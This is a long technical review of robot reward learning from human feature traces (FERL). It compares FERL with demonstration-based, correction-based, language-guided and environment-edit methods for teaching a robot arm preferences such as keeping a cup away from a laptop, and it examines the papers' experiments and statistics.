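Strictly, the first average in the gradient should cover every possible trajectory, weighted by its probability under the model. FERL replaces it with the single best path for each start and goal. Doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged, so the demonstrations can only determine the ratios between the weights. This helps explain how so few demonstrations can be enough. With three features, the robot has to find two ratios. With one feature there are no ratios to find, so the demonstration only has to show whether the person wants the feature low or high.

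The demonstrations still have to include situations where the features conflict. If every demonstration starts and ends far from the laptop, the laptop feature's total is zero for both the person and the robot, and its weight never changes. If the person can avoid the laptop without lifting the cup, the robot learns that she cares about both avoiding the laptop and keeping the cup low, but not which she would give up. With only one demonstration of a task that has several features, the robot may therefore learn weights that fit that demonstration but fail elsewhere.

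Bobu and colleagues note that their approach doesn't require a weighted sum. A small neural network could combine the learned features, and the person could compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. They chose a sum to keep the number of unknowns small, since the person teaches the features separately so that the robot has little left to learn from demonstrations. The offline version depends on the person thinking of every feature in advance. If she forgets one, the reward is missing a feature, which is the problem the online version was designed to handle.

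### What a common scale fixes

Rescaling each learned feature to run from 0 to 1 makes the weights comparable, but the scale also affects learning. Suppose the laptop feature in the worked example ran from 0 to 10. Its total would fall from 40 to 10, and its new weight would be 30 instead of 3. The laptop penalty along the original trajectory would then be 30 × 40 = 1,200 instead of 12. The scale affects both the weight and the total, so a feature ten times as large gets a hundred times the influence from the same push. It would also nearly always be picked as the feature that changed most.

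Rescaling can't make features perfectly comparable, because the robot takes the highest and lowest values from the traces. If the person starts her table traces 40 cm above the table when the arm can reach 80 cm, a value of 1 stands for 40 cm instead of 80 cm. The weight can make up for this, since doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. Repeated fitting can find the right weight offline, but online the robot changes the weight only slightly after each push, so it may need more pushes to reach the right value.

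A constant error matters even less. If the learned laptop feature is 0.1 too high in every state, the totals for two trajectories with the same number of states are too high by the same amount, so the error cancels when the robot compares them. Trajectories in the 2020 planning set-up have the same number of states because they all take the same total time.

### What an error in shape does

No weight can correct a feature with the wrong shape. Suppose the person sits across from the laptop, so moving the cup away from the laptop brings it closer to her. She cares equally about keeping the cup away from the laptop and from herself, so both features have a weight of 10. Closeness to the laptop should fall linearly with distance over 30 cm, but the robot has learned the square of that function, which is also consistent with the traces. The invented numbers below give the cost at the point where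 the cup passes between the laptop and the person.

| Distance from the laptop | Closeness to the person | Closeness to the laptop, true | Closeness to the laptop, learned | True cost | Cost the robot computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 cm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 30 cm | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

It would be best for her if the robot passed 30 cm from the laptop. The robot has the right weights and the right order, but it passes at 15 cm because it underestimates how much she minds that distance.

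She could push again until the laptop weight reached 17. The robot would then compute 7.25 for 15 cm and 7 for 30 cm, and correctly choose 30 cm. But it would also overestimate the cost of crossing directly over the laptop, at 17 instead of 10. If the only alternative in another situation had a true cost of 13, the robot would take it, although she would rather have the cup cross the laptop.

A wrong shape can also keep the robot from learning the feature's weight. Suppose the learned laptop feature stays near its maximum for the first 12 cm and then drops sharply, which the training losses can favour under some conditions. A push that moves the cup from directly over the laptop to 10 cm away would hardly change the feature's total. The laptop weight would stay near 0, and because the robot updates the weight of the feature that changed most, it would probably update the table weight instead.

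Planning tends to make such errors worse, because the robot searches for the lowest-cost trajectory and is drawn toward regions where the network's value is wrongly low. A feature can be accurate on average over thousands of test states and still have one such region beside the laptop. With several learned features, there are more such regions and more trade-offs to get wrong.

### Deciding whether to keep the feature

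FERL adds every feature it learns, however poor. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that adding a wrong feature can be worse than adding none, and they suggest but do not test two ways for the robot to decide whether to accept a new one.

Their first idea is to estimate confidence, β, again with the new feature included. The robot asked for feature traces because its old features could not explain the person's push, so a good new feature should explain it. If β is still below the threshold, the robot could discard the feature or ask for more traces. The check requires nothing more from the person, since the robot already has the push. It would catch a feature that barely changes with the movement she made, such as one that mostly reflects the arm's height when she pushed it sideways.

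The test would miss a wrong feature that fits the push. Suppose all her traces led to the left and the network learned to give high values on the right side of the table. If her push also went left, this feature would explain it as well as the correct one, and β would rise. The error would show only when someone moved the laptop or pushed the arm in another direction. The test can also reject a good feature because the push was clumsy. Checking the feature against several pushes or demonstrations would be safer, but right after the first lesson the robot usually has only one.

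A related check uses held-out traces. Bobu and colleagues held out half of the traces to choose between a network trained on positions and one trained on orientations. They chose the right one in about 85% of experiments. A robot could also use held-out traces to reject a network that orders the states in them badly. But if all the traces lead to the left, the held-out ones do too, and the wrong feature will pass this check too.

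The second idea is to let the person judge the feature. The robot could show her a map of the feature's values or some of the behaviour the feature leads to. Such maps tended to make participants in the FERL user study more confident in their teaching, but the study did not test whether they could tell good features from bad ones. A map is also hard to read when the feature depends on the positions of several objects, because it shows only one arrangement at a time.

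Behaviour is easier to judge, but it depends on both the feature and its weight. If the robot shows its new path and the cup still passes too close to the laptop, the feature may be wrong or its weight may be too low. The person would have to give new traces to fix the feature or push the robot again to fix the weight. The robot could distinguish these cases by planning a few paths using only the new feature, with the laptop in different places. If the feature actually represented "the right side of the table", the cup would go to the left even when the laptop was there, and the person would see the mistake before the robot made it with a full cup.

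The robot also doesn't have to reject a doubtful feature permanently. It could keep the feature at a weight of 0, where it has no effect on the plan, and wait for more evidence. Later pushes can also undo a bad feature that already has some weight. If the robot avoids the right side of the table for no good reason, the person will eventually push it to the right, which raises the feature's total and lowers its weight. However, she would be correcting a mistake that her own lesson introduced, and the robot would have no way to tell her that.

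## Does teaching features separately give a better reward than demonstrations alone?

Giving traces is extra work, and a badly taught feature can leave the robot worse off. FERL is therefore worth using only if the person couldn't get an equally good reward by demonstrating the task a few times. Bobu and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a robot with one missing feature, and in 2022 they added tests on a robot that starts with no features. Both papers compare FERL with a form of deep inverse reinforcement learning called ME-IRL (ME stands for maximum entropy).

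### One missing feature

The online experiments used three tasks on the real JACO arm. In each task the robot had exact formulas for two features and lacked a third.

| Task | Known feature that matters | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop Missing | distance from the table | closeness to the laptop |
| Table Missing | closeness to the laptop | distance from the table |
| Proxemics Missing | distance from the table | closeness to a person |

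The other known feature was the tilt of the cup. Its true weight was 0, and the two features in the table each had a true weight of 10. The researchers included the tilt to see whether each method could learn to ignore an irrelevant feature.

FERL received up to ten traces of the missing feature, plus a push. The baseline, ME-IRL, received up to ten demonstrations. Its network used two hidden layers of 128 units to reduce the 27 coordinates to one number, and a last layer combined that number with the known features. ME-IRL could therefore learn one extra feature, much like FERL, but had to learn it from demonstrations.

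An expert recorded 20 demonstrations per task and tried to make them informative. For Laptop Missing, some demonstrations started far from the laptop, so that only height mattered. Some started near the table and went around the laptop, and in the rest both features mattered. Starts and goals varied throughout.

Demonstrations averaged 61 states. Traces averaged 39 states according to the 2021 paper and 31 according to the 2022 paper. Neither paper explains the difference, though they almost certainly describe the same experiment because their test statistics are identical. ME-IRL had more data by either figure, with about 610 states in ten demonstrations compared with 390 or 310 in ten traces.

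The researchers scored the learned rewards in three ways. One of these, *reward error*, compares the learned reward with the true one in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, as in the tests of single features. A reward's scale and zero point don't affect which path is best, so they rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the squared differences.

To measure *path quality*, the researchers had the robot plan paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions under each learned reward. They scored each path with the true reward and divided by the best possible score for the same start and goal. All the rewards are negative, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and higher is worse. If the best path scores −20 and the robot's path scores −26, the ratio is 1.3.

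The third measure, *test probability*, appears only in the 2022 paper. The researchers planned 100 paths with the true reward and calculated how probable each one was under the learned reward. For this they used the noisily rational model and 100 sampled alternatives for each start and goal. They fitted β separately for each method so that a badly chosen constant wouldn't lower either method's score.

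FERL did better on all three. Its reward error was lower with every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) and kept falling as the expert added traces, while ME-IRL's error showed no such trend. ME-IRL's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.025), although that test appears to use only six values. Maps of the rewards show that ME-IRL roughly located the laptop or the person, but surrounded it with a broad region of low reward and did not capture the trade-off with the other feature.

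FERL's paths were also better (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). Its rewards gave the best paths higher probabilities, though Bobu and colleagues report no significance test for the probabilities.

### Starting with no features

The offline experiments made the reward more complex by adding one feature at a time. In the One Feature task, only distance from the table mattered. Two Features added closeness to the laptop, and Three Features added closeness to a person. All the features in a task counted equally. ME-IRL now had to learn the whole reward from the 27 coordinates.

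In this version, FERL needs demonstrations as well as traces, so Bobu and colleagues again gave ME-IRL the larger budget. The table shows the maximum for each task. The state counts are based on the 2022 paper's averages of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

| Task | ME-IRL | States | FERL | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Feature | 10 demonstrations | 640 | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 374 |
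| Two Features | 20 demonstrations | 1,280 | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 748 |
| Three Features | 30 demonstrations | 1,920 | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 1,122 |

They left out the smallest setting, one trace against one demonstration, because FERL's extra demonstration would have given it more data than the baseline.

On the One Feature task, ME-IRL learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and its paths were as good as FERL's. It did worse than FERL on the other two tasks. Across all three tasks, FERL had a lower reward error than ME-IRL (F(1, 535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001).

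The result for path quality is weaker. The methods did not differ significantly over all three tasks. Bobu and colleagues suspected that the One Feature task was masking a difference, and they found one when they dropped that task (F(1, 397) = 5.75, with a reported p of 0.0097). The reported p doesn't match the F value, which corresponds to a p of about 0.017. The result is significant by the usual threshold either way, but the researchers chose this analysis after the planned one found no significant difference. Their reason is sensible, because there is little reason to expect separate teaching to help much when there is only one simple feature to learn.

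### Features taught by novices

Those comparisons used an expert's traces. Bobu and colleagues also built rewards from features that the 12 non-experts had taught in the simulator. The baseline, ME-IRL, still used expert demonstrations from the real arm, which gave it an advantage. The researchers measured only reward error.

When one feature was missing, FERL still clearly outperformed learning from demonstrations alone (F(1, 62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). When the whole reward was built from novice-taught features, the two methods did not differ significantly.

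The number of imperfect features probably explains part of this. Suppose there are two features, each running from 0 to 1 with a weight of 10, and a novice-taught feature can be wrong by up to 0.15 in any state. The robot is choosing between two positions with true costs of 12 and 8. If one feature is novice-taught and the other is exact, each cost can be off by at most 1.5, so the gap of 4 can shrink by at most 3 and the robot still picks the lower-cost position. If both are novice-taught, the gap can shrink by 6, which is enough to reverse the choice.

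Errors in different features can also cancel, so the average reward error is smaller than the worst case. Call a feature's mean squared error σ², and assume that the robot has the right weights. In the online tasks, half of the reward comes from an exact formula, so the reward error after rescaling is σ²/4. With two novice-taught features, it is σ²/2 if their errors are independent and σ² if they are identical. With three, it ranges from σ²/3 to σ². Assuming independence seems optimistic, because participants found distances hard to judge on a flat screen, and someone who drags the arm too far from the laptop may also drag it too far from the person.

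The robot also has to fit the weights using the faulty features. Suppose a novice's traces make the laptop zone too wide, and the expert's demonstration passes just outside the true zone. The path falls inside the learned zone, so the robot infers that the expert didn't mind being close to the laptop and wrongly lowers the weight on closeness. In the online version, a push that updates only the new feature doesn't change the weights on the exact features.

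Bobu and colleagues attribute much of the noise to the simulator. ME-IRL's results vary so much that a moderate advantage would be hard to detect, so finding no difference doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

### Why separate teaching might help

Bobu and colleagues offer three explanations for FERL's advantage. Unlike demonstrations, feature traces cover bad states and put states in order. FERL also learns the features before it learns how much each one matters.

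The experiments don't separate these explanations, but they provide some evidence about them. In the online tasks, both methods combined one learned number with the known features, so the form of the reward can't account for much of the gap. The difference must come mainly from the data and from learning the feature first. For the offline tasks, the 2022 paper included an extra baseline that replaced the learned features with up to ten random ones from untrained networks and fitted only the weights. It did consistently worse than ME-IRL, which suggests that the form of the reward explains little there too, because a weighted sum is of little use without meaningful features.

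The demonstrations did include some bad states, because the expert started some of them directly above the laptop. ME-IRL can learn less from these than one might expect, because it compares the person's path with the robot's own best path between the same start and goal. The starting state is on both paths, so its contribution cancels, and the network has to infer that the state was bad from how the two paths leave it. In a feature trace, the starting state is compared with every later state.

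Neither paper includes a baseline that uses the traces to train a single reward network. Such a baseline would have helped to show whether the trace data or the separate features matter more.

### How fair was the comparison?

Bobu and colleagues matched the data by number of states, which doesn't measure a person's effort, and they didn't record how long the expert took or how tiring the work was. A demonstration is longer than a trace and has to get everything right at once, but before giving a trace the person has to move the arm to a suitable start, which may be an unsafe position. Nobody knows which takes more effort per minute. ME-IRL's error in the online tasks did not fall steadily between one demonstration and ten, so a few more demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap with FERL, though Bobu and colleagues concede that many more might.

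The true rewards also suited FERL, because each was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the expert taught or the robot already had. A real person may care about something she forgot to teach, or may mind the cup being near the laptop only when it is also high above the table, which a weighted sum cannot express. This matters less online, where ME-IRL had a similar structure and the same known features. Offline, FERL began with the right number of features and the right way to combine them, while ME-IRL had to learn both. The experiments measure the benefit of teaching features only when the person correctly names every feature that matters, though letting her pass on that knowledge is arguably the point of the method.

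Reward error is a measure that favors FERL. Traces deliberately visit bad states, and the test counts every reachable state equally, including many that no sensible path would enter. ME-IRL has little information about those states and often needs little. The F values allow a rough comparison of how much the method affects reward error and path quality, though the papers don't make this comparison. Online, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward error that task and amount of data don't explain, and about 2.5% for path quality. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because path quality also varies with how hard each start and goal is. Still, FERL's lead is much clearer in the learned reward than in the robot's movements.

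Accuracy away from good paths has some value, because a robot may start above the laptop, or someone may push it there, and it must then choose a direction. That is a reason to report both measures and to give path quality more weight.

Another difficulty is that rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 can let a single outlier inflate the error. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except in one test state, where it is so low that rescaling squeezes all the other values into the top tenth of the range. If the true values are spread evenly, the mean squared error is then about 0.27, whereas a useless reward that gave 0.5 everywhere would score 0.08. FERL is less exposed because it has already rescaled each feature. The papers don't report whether ME-IRL's rewards had such outliers. The maps show real mistakes, so rescaling cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a measure based on how the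 rewards rank the states would have avoided the problem.

The path measure has its own statistical weakness. The degrees of freedom imply 600 paths, or exactly 100 for each method in each task. All 100 therefore seem to come from one learned reward, but the test treats them as independent results. ME-IRL's rewards varied a good deal between sets of demonstrations, so a different set might have changed the size of the gap.

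Experts supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights, even in the tests with novice-taught features. This makes the comparison fair, because ME-IRL also had expert data and any drop in performance must come from the features. But no novice went through the whole process of pushing the arm, teaching the feature and pushing again, and a novice's clumsy push could give a good feature the wrong weight.

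### A rival that learns without features

All these results come from FERL's designers, who also built the baseline. Ngui and colleagues tested FERL independently but scored only individual features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, provides an outside comparison of the robot's final behaviour.

Their own method fits neural networks that map each state directly to a reward. It assumes that whatever the person does is better than small variations of it. For every demonstration, it creates slightly bent copies of the path and trains the networks to give the original a higher total reward. For every correction, it trains them to give the corrected stretch a higher total reward than both the robot's original stretch and bent copies of the correction. This provides examples of worse behaviour without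 the person having to act them out, though only close to the paths she showed. If the robot already knows some features, the networks can use them as extra inputs.

A mix of demonstrations, corrections and rankings is a stronger baseline than demonstrations alone. In an experiment with simulated people, Mehta and Losey's method produced significantly better behaviour when it learned from two of each than when it learned from six demonstrations.

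For the comparison with FERL, ten simulated people taught a real UR10 arm to keep close to the table, avoid a laptop, or carry a cup upright. Each task had two features, the distance to the goal and one specific to the task. The robot started with both features, only the distance to the goal, or neither. Each person gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey also included Coactive, a method that fits weights to a fixed list of features. They measured *regret*, the true reward of the ideal path minus that of the robot's path, so lower is better. The table shows how their method compared after all 20 inputs.

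| Features the robot knew | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | no significant difference | worse than FERL, similar to Coactive | worse than FERL and Coactive |
| Distance to the goal only | better than FERL, no significant difference from Coactive | better than both | better than both |
| Neither | better than both | better than both | better than both |

FERL did as well or better when it had exact formulas, but did worse in all six cases where it had to learn a feature, even though the simulated people gave it ten traces for each missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs. This suggests that the learned features were the problem, because the weighted sum worked well with exact ones. On the table task with one feature missing, FERL didn't clearly beat Coactive, although Coactive had no way to represent height.

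It is hard to tell what went wrong, because Mehta and Losey don't report how accurate the learned features were. They also describe the traces inconsistently. In their procedure, FERL gets ten traces per missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs, but in their results section, it learns the feature from the first four interactions. Learning from four poorly varied traces would be much harder than learning from ten good ones.

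The experiment also differs from those of Bobu and colleagues in ways that favour the new method. Nineteen corrections are a lot, and each one fixes the path the robot has just taken, so a flexible network can improve exactly where it needs to. FERL's online version is meant for a robot that has received one push, and the significance tests don't cover that stage. Mehta and Losey also seem to have measured regret on the task the person was teaching, and they describe no tests with new starting points or a moved laptop, where FERL's advantage, if it exists, should be greatest. Like Bobu and colleagues, Mehta and Losey tested their own method against a baseline they had set up.

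Together, the two sets of results support a narrower claim than either paper's. With good traces and little other input, FERL learns a more accurate reward than a network trained on a few demonstrations. Nobody has shown that FERL beats a feature-free method that also learns from repeated corrections.

### When the person leaves a feature out

In another experiment, Mehta and Losey showed what can happen to a feature-based reward when its list of features stays incomplete. They simulated 500 people whose preferences depended on the arm's height and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two paths they preferred. The feature-based method was DemPref, which estimates the weights from demonstrations and then refines them with the answers.

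DemPref beat Mehta and Losey's method when DemPref was given all three features. When one was missing, its behaviour got worse with more answers, because it used every answer as evidence about the two features it had and became more confident in the wrong weights. Mehta and Losey's network could learn about the missing feature from the raw state, and it ended with lower regret.

FERL's offline version would face the same difficulty if the person forgot to teach a feature. Combining the two approaches might avoid the problem. A robot could give a trace-taught feature to Mehta and Losey's network as an extra input, and the network could still learn whatever the person left out from the raw coordinates. No published comparison appears to include this combination. It would have a drawback, because even with exact features as inputs, their network did worse than FERL on the laptop and cup tasks,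 since it first has to learn to rely on those inputs.

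## What can a trace of the robot's motion not teach?

When a robot's hand moves away from a laptop, the elbow also swings, the wrist turns, and the hand approaches one edge of the table. Any quantity that changes steadily along the trace puts the states in the right order, so the network can fit the traces by learning the wrong quantity. These *misleading correlations* hold in the traces but not in other situations. Better inputs remove some of them, but others remain as long as only the robot moves.

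### Which numbers the network sees

A 7-joint arm can keep its hand in one place while its elbow moves. If the elbow moved outwards with the hand in every laptop trace, the network may learn to rely partly on the elbow. It will then give different values to two states in which the hand is equally close to the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues found that the amount of input matters a great deal. The table shows the four versions of the state they discuss.

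| Size of the state | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97 numbers | 7 joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, 6 object coordinates, 63 numbers for the orientation of every joint | the network frequently relied on misleading correlations |
| 36 numbers | joint and object coordinates, plus the orientation of the hand only | two of the six features suffered badly |
| 27 numbers | joint and object coordinates | good features, except that the one about two objects was only roughly right |
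| 9 numbers | coordinates of the hand and the two objects | the feature about two objects was right in detail too |

With the extra coordinates, the network doesn't have to learn the arm's geometry, but each one adds a quantity that can change along with the feature.

With 36 numbers, the two features the network learned less well were distance from a person and closeness to a laptop in a new location. Bobu and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because both depend on position in a more complicated way than the basic laptop feature does. The zone around a person is longer in front than at the sides, and when the laptop moves, the network has to compare two positions instead of learning one.

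The researchers then used held-out traces to choose between positions and orientation automatically. The robot trained for 10 epochs on each set of inputs, kept the set with the lower loss on the held-out half of the traces, and then trained on all the traces. This rule chose correctly in about 85% of experiments and repaired the two damaged features. It also made the results more variable, because a wrong choice made the learned feature worse.

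The rule can only choose between sets of inputs that somebody has already defined. It would fail if the person minded a tilted cup only above the laptop, because that feature needs both position and orientation. It also can't remove misleading coordinates within a set. For the last improvement in the table, the researchers themselves had to pick out the nine numbers that the two-object feature needs.

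### Asking which inputs matter

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask the person which inputs are relevant. They tested a version of this, with simulated answers, in their study of spatial concepts such as "near" and "above". The robot asked whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on where the objects are in the room or only on where they are relative to each other, and whether their size matters. Each answer let the robot drop some inputs, which considerably sped up learning for all nine concepts in that study.

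Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave this job to a language model. The person provides demonstrations and an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. The language model then marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant or irrelevant. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would make any mistake permanent, so the robot keeps them and adds a penalty to its training loss:

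masking loss = sum of |reward after adding noise to input j − original reward| over all irrelevant inputs j

Suppose the language model labels the person's position irrelevant, but adding noise to it changes the reward from −3 to −3.8. This adds 0.8 to the loss, so training makes the reward less sensitive to that position. If the label is wrong and the demonstrations clearly depend on the position, they can still outweigh the penalty.

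Given clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant input, but about a fifth of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. That share rose to nearly half when the instructions left out the object or the relationship. In simulation, a reward network that received the instructions without the masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one trained with the masks. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the masks reduced average regret by 45%.

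*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses language for a similar purpose. People choose between two behaviours and explain why in their own words, and the explanations help the reward model rely less on misleading cues.

Neither method uses feature traces. The masking penalty could be added to FERL's losses fairly easily, since it works for any function of the state, but no published study appears to have tried this.

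Even with the right inputs, more than one feature can fit the traces. The laptop feature needs the positions of both the hand and the laptop, so a mask can't remove either. If the laptop never moves during teaching, a feature based on its spot on the table fits the traces as well as one based on the laptop itself, and traces can distinguish the two only if something other than the robot moves.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

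Ngui and colleagues developed a method for this called FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces). The robot repeats the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the arm passes over the laptop, for example, the person slides the laptop out from under the arm's path. The recorded states form an *environment trace*, which the robot learns from as it would from any other trace.

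Suppose the hand is above the laptop, a cup stands 20 cm to the right, and the left edge of the table is 60 cm away. The table below compares moving the hand 30 cm to the left with moving the laptop 30 cm to the left.

| Distance | When the hand moves | When the laptop moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hand to laptop | 0 to 30 cm | 0 to 30 cm |
| Hand to cup | 20 to 50 cm | stays at 20 cm |
| Hand to the left edge of the table | 60 to 30 cm | stays at 60 cm |
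| Laptop to cup | stays at 20 cm | 20 to 50 cm |

A network that had learned to avoid the cup would give every state in the environment trace the same value. The ordering loss penalises such ties, so training would push the network to respond to the laptop's position instead.

Ngui and colleagues argue that because the robot's motion is fixed, only the object that moved can explain the edit. The edit therefore identifies the object, but not always the relationship that matters. In the example, the laptop also moves away from the cup, so the person might be protecting it in case the cup on the table spills. Only the distance between the hand and the laptop changes in both columns. This suggests that mixing the two kinds of trace would be more informative than using either alone. Ngui and colleagues call the two kinds complementary but report separate results for each.

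Environment traces should also teach preferences that have nothing to do with the robot's position. If someone wants cups kept away from laptops, they can show this by moving the cup, whereas moving an empty robot hand doesn't change the distance between the two objects. Ngui and colleagues give this as one of their motivations, but none of their experiments tests a feature that relates two objects on the table.

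### Two ways to represent a scene

FERL's network takes a fixed list of numbers as input. Ngui and colleagues built two alternatives that work with any number of objects and can also use facts about them, such as whether a cup is open.

Their *relational model* describes each object separately. For every object, it calculates the position of the hand relative to the object, the distance to the object's centre, and the distance to its outline. It adds the object's type, its attributes (such as open, fragile or hot), and the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. A small network then gives each object a score g, and the model combines the scores:

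φ = softplus(0.5 × log[sum of exp(g / 0.5) over all objects])

The value inside the softplus is close to the highest score. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores −1, this value is 2.001, so the cup makes almost no difference. The model then rescales φ to run from 0 to 1.

Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop 10 cm to the left is equivalent to moving the hand 10 cm to the right. So what it learns from an environment trace applies directly to movements of the robot. However, the model handles only the hand and one object at a time, so it cannot represent an open cup standing next to a laptop.

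The *graph model* represents the scene as a network of points, with one for the hand, one for the centre of each object, and eight around each object's outline. Links between the points carry relative positions and distances. In each round of calculation, the model updates every point's description using information from the points linked to it. The final description of the hand determines the feature's value. Nobody has to specify in advance which distances are useful.

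That freedom brings back the problem of misleading correlations. A large object such as the table could dominate the calculation, and the network could infer from it where the hand is in the room. Ngui and colleagues therefore also tried a version called SoftGraph, which divides each relative position by a constant plus the distance. With a constant of 20 cm, an object 10 cm away gives 10/30 = 0.33, and one 2 m away gives 200/220 = 0.91. No object's value can exceed 1, however far away or large the object is, but the signal is weaker. SoftGraph also performs one round of calculation instead of two, so it can only handle relations between pairs.

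### Three tests with a laptop

In the familiar first scenario, the robot should not pass over a laptop. The second put a cup that didn't matter next to the laptop, and tested the learned feature with the laptop somewhere else. In the third, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while it carried an open cup.

For the third scenario, Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces. The person moves the robot while it carries a closed cup, and the loss encourages the network to give every state in the trace the same value. They used equal numbers of these traces and ordinary ones with the open cup. No-preference traces fill a gap in FERL, which assumes that the feature falls along every trace. This assumption conflicts with one of FERL's own suggested traces, along the line between two objects, where the feature should stay constant. No-preference traces might resolve that conflict too, but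 nobody appears to have tested this.

| Scenario and traces | FERL's network | Relational model | Graph and SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, robot moves | learned the feature | learned the feature | learned it, though Graph needed more traces |
| Laptop, laptop moves | found only small areas of high value above the laptop | learned the feature | learned too wide an area |
| Laptop beside a cup, robot moves | failed | failed | failed |
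| Laptop beside a cup, laptop moves | failed | learned a feature close to the true one | learned too wide an area |
| Open or closed cup, robot moves | learned the same feature for both cups | less accurate than the graph models for the closed cup | close to zero error for the closed cup |

In the second scenario, every model that learned from the robot's movements gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup originally stood. Only the relational model learned the right feature from environment traces, but the graph models handled the open and closed cups best.

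The graph models' wide zones would make the robot take unnecessary detours. If the person minds the cup only within 30 cm of the laptop but the learned zone extends to 50 cm, the robot would also avoid the extra 20 cm. On a crowded table, that might take it closer to something that does matter. Lowering the feature's weight would shorten the detours, but it would also make the robot less careful directly above the laptop.

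Ngui and colleagues attribute FERL's poor results with environment traces to its input containing too little information about the scene, yet that input includes the positions of the objects. By moving the laptop between robot traces, Bobu and colleagues had already taught FERL's network a laptop feature that worked in new locations. Ngui and colleagues don't describe testing this simpler approach in the cup scenario. If the person had moved the two objects independently between robot traces, FERL's network might have learned to tell them apart, though perhaps only with many more traces.

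Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and ran no user study, so it is unknown whether other people would realise when to move the robot and when to move an object. They also entered the objects' attributes by hand. If they had not listed "open" as an attribute, none of the models could have learned the third preference, so a missing attribute causes much the same problem as a missing feature. They propose replacing the hand-made list with descriptions from a pretrained network, but have not tested this.

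A trace with one laptop also doesn't show whether the person cares about that laptop, all laptops or all electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) handles this with spoken or written corrections. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model can add a laptop feature, widen it to cover other electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In simple grid worlds, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed a wider version of an existing one.

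### From known positions to camera data

All these methods assume that the robot knows where the objects are. A robot in a home has to work that out from cameras and depth sensors, which produce much larger inputs. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, compared with 27 in FERL's usual state. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that FERL would need more work before it could learn from images, because a network trained on only a few traces could fit far too many misleading correlations.

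Their study of spatial concepts offers a way around this. The method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), relies on a simulator, where the exact position, orientation and size of every object are available. It has two stages:

1. A person labels simulated arrangements of objects, and a small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes.
2. The simulator generates 80,000 random arrangements along with the data that a depth sensor would record for each. The small network labels them all, and a larger network learns the concept from the sensor data.

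The person helps only in the first stage, where the input is simple enough for a few hundred answers to be useful. After the second stage, the robot can use the larger network with a real sensor and no longer needs the exact positions.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with training the larger network directly on the human-labelled arrangements. They tested both on 20,000 arrangements, half of them positive, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With PCB, accuracy reached at least 80% on most concepts after 500 labels. With direct training, it eventually reached about 70% on three concepts that depend mainly on position. The other six concepts, such as whether a mug is upright, depend on the shapes of objects, and accuracy on them stayed near chance.

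They also tested whether the robot could use the concepts to decide where to put things. Starting from 1,000 arrangements in which a concept did not hold, the robot moved one object to wherever the learned network gave the highest value. With PCB, more than half of the positions were correct, while for several of the directly trained concepts barely more than 10% were. This is a stricter test than classification, because an optimiser will find any position that the network wrongly scores highly.

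A real Franka arm with a depth camera then used the learned concepts to place new objects. Bobu and colleagues report that it found good positions, but they give no success rate. Placed objects sometimes hit the one they were meant to be near, because the method did not check for collisions. The method could also fail when one object hid much of another.

A feature trace puts many states in order but doesn't mark the boundary between "near" and "not near". The yes-or-no labels in PCB mark that boundary but give little information about differences between states on the same side of it. A cup 5 cm from a can and a cup 25 cm away may both be labeled "near", although a person who dislikes having the cup near the can may mind the first much more.

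The second stage does not depend on how the small network learned, so a feature taught with traces could also label the simulated sensor data. That would combine FERL's graded values with PCB's use of a camera. There appears to be no published test of this combination, and any errors in the traces would carry over to the larger network. Training that network would also require a simulator with suitable objects.

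PCB's evidence about people is limited too, because a program supplied the answers by applying each concept's formula. The method still worked when about 1% to 10% of the answers were wrong, but its accuracy fell sharply at 25%. These errors were random, whereas a real person might consistently misjudge certain arrangements.

### Constraints, comfort, speed and danger

Some features are hard to teach with traces even when the inputs are right. Bobu and colleagues expect sharp limits to be cumbersome to teach, such as a rule that the hand must never cross the edge of the table. The correct feature stays at its maximum on one side and drops to zero at the edge, but the ordering loss rewards a decrease between every two states, so it can favour a gradual slope. The person could start each trace just inside the edge and stop just beyond it, but she would have to do this along the whole edge.

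Even a perfectly learned limit would only be a penalty in FERL's reward. If crossing the edge adds a penalty of 30 and the alternative route adds 35, the robot will cross. A planner that treats the feature as a strict rule would avoid this. PCB's yes-or-no labels are a more natural way to teach a boundary, and its simulated tests included concepts with cutoffs at 45 degrees or 30 cm. But Bobu and colleagues did not use those concepts as strict rules for a moving robot, so the remedy is only partly tested.

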